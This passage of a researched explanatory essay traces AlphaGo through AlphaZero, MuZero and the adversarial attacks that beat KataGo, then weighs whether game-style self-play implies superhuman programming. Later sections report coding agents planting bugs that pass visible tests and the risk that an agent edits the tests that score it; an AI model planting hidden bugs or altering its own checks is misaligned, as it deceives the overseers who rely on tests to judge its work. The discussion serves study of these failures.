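The search tries C next, even though C has the worst results so far, because it has simulated C only a few times. If the new simulation returns −0.4, C's average falls to −0.15 and its total to about 0.57, and the search tries B next. If it returns +0.8, C's average rises to +0.05 and its total to 0.77, and the search tries C again.

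The policy network matters most early in the search. UCT has to try every legal move at least once, because an unvisited move has an infinite bonus. In Go, that takes about 250 simulations per position before the search can concentrate on promising moves. AlphaGo's rule gives an unlikely move a small initial bonus, so the search can try likelier moves first.

When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast roll-out. When the search ended, it played the most visited move. In the example, A has the most visits but B has the better average. The match version of AlphaGo searched for longer when this happened.

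AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, trained only on human games, than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans pick from a wider range of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrated on a single best move. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo only indirectly, by supplying the games that trained the value network.

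### AlphaGo's matches

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (professional ranks run from 1 to 9 dan), and won the formal match 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. The two also played five faster, informal games, and Fan Hui won two of them.

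Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, played AlphaGo in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. After seeing AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, he had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won 4–1, while tens of millions watched online (Taylor, 2016, *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*).

Lee's forecast may have been reasonable for the October program, but DeepMind had since trained larger networks. In the company's later tournament between versions, the program that beat Lee was rated 3,739 and the one that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144. With a 595-point advantage, the newer version should win about 97 of every 100 games against the older one.

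Two moves from the match became famous. One was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally prefer the third or fourth. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. David Silver, who led the research, said afterwards that the policy network had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo could still find the move because the selection rule gives an untried move a bonus that grows with the number of visits to the position. With c at 5, a move with that probability has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits and 0.5 after a million. A long search will therefore eventually try it, and will keep returning to it if the results are good. Move 37 is evidence that a program trained on human games can choose moves that humans would rarely play.

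In the fourth game Lee, who was behind, played a stone at move 78 that wedged between two of AlphaGo's. The policy network had rated this move about as unlikely as move 37, so the search had barely explored it, and AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was still around 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at about move 87. Later analysis found that accurate replies would have kept AlphaGo ahead. The search saves computation by concentrating on moves the policy network considers likely, which leaves it open to strong moves that the network considers improbable. Researchers have since built attacks that beat much stronger Go programs.

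| Date | Human | Program | Human's score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui | AlphaGo | 0–5 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | 1–4 |
| January 2017 | Top professionals, online | AlphaGo Master | 0–60 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie | AlphaGo Master | 0–3 |

The match against Lee did not by itself show that AlphaGo was superhuman. The rating lists put Ke Jie of China first, although Taylor calls Lee the world's best player. Even against an equal opponent, a player will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. The 60 online games are stronger evidence. If the professionals had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 only about one time in twenty. A chance below 5% corresponds to a rating gap of more than 500 points. Those games were fast, which favours the machine, but Ke Jie's three losses came at a normal pace.

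AlphaGo took about 15 months to go from its first win over a professional to beating top players decisively. Comparable progress in chess took 17 years, from Deep Thought's win over Larsen to Hydra's rout of Adams.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo used its networks to guide its search, but they learned little from the results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, describes AlphaGo Zero, which trains its network on the results of its own search. It uses no human games or roll-outs. A single network, which starts with random weights, gives both the move probabilities p and the estimated result v.

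The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before each move, in about 0.4 seconds. Because the search looks ahead, the moves it visits most are usually better than those the network alone rates most probable. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its prediction of the winner towards the actual result. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

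In the three-move example, the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search visited them 70, 25 and 5 times, so the new targets are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and π stands for the targets. With the old probabilities the second part comes to 0.774. It would fall to its minimum of 0.746 if the network matched the search exactly. If v was 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, the first part adds 0.81, which pushes the estimate up.

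A system that trains on its own output could reinforce its own mistakes. The rules of Go reduce this risk because they determine who won, so each game's result gives the network information it did not produce. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves the network rated as unlikely. During training, a new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it could be used to generate the self-play games.

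AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

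The hardware needed to play also shrank. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs, and the one that beat Lee used 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in one machine. Google DeepMind (2017) put the rated power of the chips at over 40,000 watts for the Fan Hui version and about 10,000 watts for the Lee version.

In training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had seen. It mastered ladders, a capturing pattern that can run across the whole board, late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

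The program still had some human help. Its designers gave it the rules and the scoring method, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not affect the game.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applies the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. It allows for draws, does not use the board's symmetry, and updates one network continuously, without test matches between versions. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The results below are from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018).

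| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, but many accounts that repeat this figure omit the hardware. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated the self-play games and another 16 trained the network. Nine hours of training on 5,000 TPUs is equivalent to about five years on one. AlphaZero used four TPUs in the matches themselves. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told Scientific American that AlphaZero can learn chess knowledge automatically, at least for those who have Google's 5,000 TPUs.

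Chess programmers had strongly criticised an earlier match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched.

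Tord Romstad, who co-created Stockfish, objected that these settings made the score almost meaningless. Stockfish has rules for spending more time on difficult moves, and a fixed minute per move makes them useless. It ran on 64 threads, more than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory for that many, and the version was a year old. Others complained that Stockfish had no book of prepared openings.

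The thousand-game match of 2018 addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book.

The critics were right about the margin, though. AlphaZero scored 64% in 2017, a lead of about 100 Elo points, give or take 30. In 2018 it scored 57%, a lead of about 52 points. It was still clearly the stronger program under those conditions. No test could put the two on equal hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs.

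AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches using learned predictions instead. Its network turns the board into a list of numbers and learns to predict how each move changes them. MuZero still needed the real game to supply the legal moves in the current position and the final result. It remained superhuman at all three board games and also set records on Atari video games without being given their rules.

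### How human Go changed

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. The professionals who kept playing improved.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's winning chances after each move with the chances after the program's own choice, and counted a smaller loss as a better move. By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo.

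Shin and colleagues also counted novel moves, which created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. After AlphaGo, these moves became more common and more likely to be good. The researchers suggest that seeing programs depart from traditional strategy encouraged players to experiment.

Copying may account for part of the improvement. Strong programs became freely available from late 2017, and professionals began to study openings with them. A player who memorises a program's opening moves will score well when a similar program rates them, even without understanding the moves. The study also has no comparison group, since all professionals gained access to strong programs at about the same time. But the timing of the improvement, after decades of little change, is consistent with the programs having helped, and the program used to rate the moves evaluates them far more accurately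 than any human.

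## Experiments on why the game programs are strong and where they fail

Match results show when programs passed the best people, but not why, because each new program differed from the last in several ways. AlphaGo Zero, for example, differed from the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in its network, its training and its search. Researchers have tested the effects of some of these changes separately. Others have defeated superhuman Go programs using programs that a novice can beat.

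### Human games and self-play

Silver and colleagues tested the value of human examples by training two copies of the same network, one through self-play and the other to predict moves in games between strong human players on an internet server. The self-play copy was beating the human-trained copy within 24 hours, although the human-trained copy was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games.

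A network trained to predict human moves also learns to copy human mistakes, while self-play rewards any move that leads to a win.

The experiment compares two complete ways of training, so it doesn't show that human examples hurt a program that later trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master had the same kind of network and training as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-written features. It beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not prevent superhuman play. It was rated 4,858, below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, and either the human games or the other differences may have held it back. AlphaGo Zero's higher rating does show that human games were not necessary.

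Network design greatly affected playing strength. The team trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and paired each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using a single network to both suggest moves and estimate the winner added about 600 more. Each gain is about as large as the gap between the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and the one that beat Lee Sedol.

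### Playing without search

Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, where it played the move it rated most probable. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, which is 89 points below the version that beat Fan Hui. The network alone should therefore score about 37% against that version and about 2% against the version that beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo Zero needed search to be superhuman.

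Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how strong a chess network can get without search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to imitate Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish analyze each legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning with each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

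The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The network sometimes failed to finish off a won game, and programs play on in lost positions where people tend to resign. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

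The researchers ran a separate tournament in which all the players met each other:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that follows AlphaZero's method. For both programs, the table uses the stronger of two ways to play from the network alone. Adding 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo points and Leela's by 440. The transformer was rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data, so it should score about 8.5% against that setting.

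When the transformer's five best moves in a game all looked more than 99% certain to win, the team let Stockfish choose among them, because the transformer tended to switch between winning plans.

These networks still depend on search because they learned from its results, the transformer from Stockfish's searches and the AlphaZero and Leela networks from their own. Training can give a network much of what search finds, but in all these tests the programs that also searched during play were stronger.

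A network can also correctly judge some positions that a search misjudges. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The paper's network rated the position as a draw and found the only move that kept the draw. A search has trouble with fortresses because nothing decisive happens within the moves it examines, which is also why 1990s programs misjudged trapped bishops.

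### Computing power in training and in play

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on computing power. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

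He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. On each board size, small amounts of training produced almost no improvement over random play. Beyond a certain point, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the networks played perfectly.

At that rate, doubling the compute adds about 150 points. Jones says this means a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He points out that the result would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Perhaps more compute lets a program find more strategies, and the best one decides the game, but Jones accepts that the similarity may be a coincidence.

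In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on a 9 by 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics processor. If the same rule held up to 19 by 19, perfect play on that board would take about 280 million times as long. Programs can surpass humans well before they reach perfect play, as they did on large Hex boards in 2020.

Jones then varied the amount of search during play. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. For example, a network that needed 480 search steps per move would need only 32. Training happens once but search is repeated on every move, so extra training reduces total compute for a program that will play many games.

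Play improved smoothly as compute increased. Jones wondered whether this was peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar curves in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. These are also small games, and none of the experiments shows that the 500-point figure applies to chess or full-sized Go.

### Hardware and software in chess

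Chess engines improved because computers became faster and programmers found better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected ratings going back to the 1960s and found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Early ratings also rose by 50 points a year, from Mac Hack VI in 1967 to Deep Thought in 1990.

Grace attributed roughly half of the gain to hardware but warned that the estimates were very noisy. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades, and about half of that progress also came from hardware. Her figures predate AlphaGo, so they describe the older methods.

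A more direct test is to run old and new engines on the same computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a match between Stockfish and Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Modern hardware clearly did not make Rebel competitive, but because Rebel lost every game, the match can't show how large the remaining gap was.

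The post's other experiment used engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home computer of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The experimenter played the two versions against each other with different amounts of thinking time, using extra time to simulate faster hardware, and concluded that compute accounted for 30 to 50% of the progress and better software for the rest.

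Software accounts for more of the total gain over longer periods, because extra speed helps less and less as an engine gets faster. The contributions of hardware and software are also hard to separate. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a proposal for experiments of this kind, points out that developers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern engines, such as tables of solved endgames. Similarly, Stockfish 13's network counts as software when the engine runs on an old machine, but training it took a great deal of computing.

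### What the successes had in common

The successful programs shared four conditions: exact rules that a computer could simulate with little computation, an unambiguous result, opponents of suitable strength, and almost unlimited practice. The experiments suggest that some of these conditions mattered more than others.

**Exact, fast rules.** All of these programs needed a fast, accurate way to find out what moves lead to, during either training or play. MuZero was superhuman while searching with learned predictions, so the search itself does not need an exact simulator. But MuZero learned those predictions from an enormous number of real games, and it could play that many only because each one took little compute.

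Every superhuman program relied on games having **an unambiguous result**. Learning programs used the result as their reward, and Stockfish's developers used results to decide which changes to keep. Nobody has run an experiment that removes this condition, so the case that it was necessary rests on every program having relied on it. In Go, human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position.

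A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game and gets little idea of which moves were better. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. This was important for programs that learned from scratch, but superhuman play did not require it, since the first chess engines to surpass humans used evaluation functions written by people.

Game programs that learn are strong partly because they can practise far more than people can. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000. Programs that learn need data on this scale. When Ruoss and colleagues cut their training set from a million games to 10,000, their larger networks began to memorise the data. Hand-written engines needed much less data because programmers supplied the knowledge.

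Every program therefore needed accurate, easily obtained feedback and a clear result. Programs that taught themselves also needed opponents of similar strength and a great deal of practice. Human examples helped but were not necessary. Search during play may also have been necessary, since none of the networks in these experiments was clearly superhuman without it.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

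Self-play should in theory remove a program's weaknesses, since any weakness gives its opponent a way to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it query that network but not inspect its internals. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

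The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. A human player would have treated the stones as dead, but under Tromp-Taylor rules their presence meant that KataGo got no points for those areas. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

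They repeated the training against this protected version. The new adversary won by real captures and also beat the original KataGo. Its training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. In the table, a visit is one pass through KataGo's search tree.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
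| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. It still lost most of those games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it convincingly. Yet its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would make it far stronger than any human. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like this, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary.

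Another member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

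### Why KataGo misjudged circular groups

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. More search helps only a little, because the same network evaluates the positions the search reaches.

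David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack, that KataGo miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the group is captured when it has none left. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network could pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group has no loops, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has five liberties and the count goes round twice, the network would get ten and treat a group in danger as safe.

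To test this explanation, Wu edited the misjudged positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, and the error disappeared. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to teach KataGo a better way of counting. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a ring. The researchers concluded that convolution was not the cause and suggested that self-play might be. A program that trains only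 against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million human games, with no self-play. They tested both on 24 games by Wang and colleagues' adversary. The attack had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Changing the design therefore helps but doesn't remove the fault. The most likely common cause is that large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so networks get little training in judging them correctly.

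### Attempts to fix the fault

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that contained rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried a more intensive defence. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence, including the vision transformer.

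| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
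| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This happens even though KataGo trained under that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on, and defending against a known attack took little effort compared with finding it. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect against new ones too. But KataGo did not learn to handle rings in general. Each new variation defeated a program that had trained against the earlier ones, even though the rings look much alike to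 a person and are equally easy for a person to handle.

### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

One view is that these are rare faults that don't change the ranking. Rings seldom matter in ordinary games, and KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. Finding the method also took a lot of computing and unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that anyone who could query a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times might find a way to beat him too.

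The comparison with Carlsen has limits. He would change his play after a few losses, whereas a fixed network can go on making the same mistake. Pelrine's method also works for a person playing without a computer's help, even against programs that the adversary never trained on. No human professional is known to have a weakness that would lose most games to a much weaker player, let alone after receiving a nine-stone head start.

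The other view is that such programs are superhuman only against ordinary play. Adam Gleave, who led the KataGo study, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

Their wording fits the evidence better. KataGo's average results against humans remain superhuman despite the attacks. But the 2022 version of KataGo would probably have lost a match against Pelrine, so it was not better than every human under all conditions. Anyone who calls a Go program superhuman should say whether its opponents know of a weakness and are free to use it.

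Winning against strong opponents is also different from choosing the best move in every legal position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests this difference in two small games, Connect Four and Chomp, where programs that solve the game exactly can check every move. No such program exists for full-sized Go, so researchers have to look for weaknesses by attacking the Go programs, and a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. Professionals had been studying with KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues found that it could not correctly judge groups of stones connected in a ring.

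## The argument from board games to programming, premise by premise

People who expect AI to become superhuman at programming soon often cite chess and Go. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. Game programs became superhuman because they could practise without limit and a computer could score every game.
2. A computer can also run code and score it.
3. Training that uses such scores now works on language models.
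4. Once AI is as good as good humans at something, it passes the best of them within a few years.
5. So superhuman programming is near.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou credits self-play and scale for AlphaGo's strength. He worked on AlphaGo and later co-founded ReflectionAI, which builds AI agents. He also concedes that the real world is messy, unbounded and harder than the most complex games. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) connect board games to programming more directly in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, where they cite AlphaZero as a model and train a software agent on problems it creates.

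The programmer Andrej Karpathy, a prominent doubter, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Wiblin (2026) uses him as an example of how sharply opinion then changed, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Other critics dispute a single premise, such as the claim that automatic scores can teach a language model anything new.

### Practice and scoring in games

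The first premise fits Go better than chess, since the first superhuman chess engines did not learn from practice. A defender of the argument can drop those engines as evidence and rely on AlphaZero, which did learn from practice.

Antonoglou goes further and says that larger networks and the move to AlphaZero rid the Go program of its blind spots. But KataGo trained in much the same way and still misjudged rings of stones.

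### Whether a computer can score programming

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, each part of a problem has its own tests, and a program earns credit for a part by passing them. A program that passes every test gets full marks, even if it would fail on an input the organisers never tried. Because the only aim is to pass the tests, a contest problem can be scored as clearly as a game of Go.

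Most software work has no such test. If a shop asks for a "simpler checkout", someone has to decide what that means before anyone can write a test for it. Existing tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check. A poor design may also cause no trouble until a programmer tries to change the code three years later, which is too long to wait for each reward in training.

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tests can miss. In its experiments, coding agents hid bugs from each other in 15 open-source projects. One agent adds a feature, writes tests for it, and then plants a bug that none of the visible tests detects. A second agent reviews the code without being told about the bug, and hidden tests check its revision. In 158 of 1,219 reviews, or 13%, the revised code passed every visible test and still contained the bug. A training reward based on the visible tests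 would have given that code the maximum score.

The hidden tests were sometimes wrong too. Minn and colleagues checked 50 of the 158 failures by hand and found three in which the test had rejected the reviewer's valid repair.

A program learning Go also can't change the rules, whereas a coding agent can often edit the tests used to score it. Wei and colleagues therefore restore the original test files before scoring a repair. They also delete the project's version history, where the agent might find the correct code.

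Defenders have two good replies. The first is that developers could build some of the missing scores. For example, they could take a project as it stood years ago, let an agent redesign part of it, and measure how easily other agents make the changes the project later needed. That would compress years of maintenance into hours, though only for changes that somebody has already thought of.

The other reply is that skills learned on scored tasks may carry over to unscored ones. Wei and colleagues gave their agent no bugs described in ordinary language during this training, yet it became better at fixing such bugs. The skill did transfer, but to a similar task, because the agent still had to repair code until it passed tests.

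### How the training works

Training a language model on automatically checked answers is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a computer scores each one, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group. For attempt i with reward r_i, it calculates an advantage:

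A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which two pass all the tests and six fail. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one program had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

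If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is zero. (In practice the formula adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The change to the model is a sum in which each attempt is multiplied by its advantage, so the scores don't change the model. The same is true when all eight pass, but Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the failures matter more, because the model most needs to learn from the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups.

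Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the program plays an equal opponent and so wins about half its games. It also gives more detailed feedback. AlphaGo Zero's search produced a training target for every move, while GRPO in its basic form gives one score to a whole attempt, so any good steps in a failed program get the same score as the bad ones.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured what this training added to a small model from the chip company NVIDIA. They first trained the model to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, then trained it further with GRPO. At each GRPO step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and a program earned a reward only if it received full credit. The table gives the model's average score with a single attempt per problem.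 ICPC is a university contest, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from imitation. When the team skipped imitation and used GRPO on the original model, the model's IOI score rose only to 24.9% after 30 steps. But these runs were short. The version they kept had trained for 39 steps, or about 40,000 attempts, which is less than 1% of the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Imitation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't explain how the strongest models improve.

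Broader measurements give the third premise more support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI ability. On three, progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and test-time compute at about the same time, so the trends can't separate their effects.

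The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, also tests programming but allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Developers had not been training their models for those conditions. Epoch AI warns that progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

### New ability or better reliability

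Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

In one of their training runs, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it now solves only the first, when before training it would almost certainly have solved both.

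Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, in questions about images and in programming. The programming results matter because a model can guess the answer to a maths problem, but is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved, but models trained to imitate a stronger model could solve new ones.

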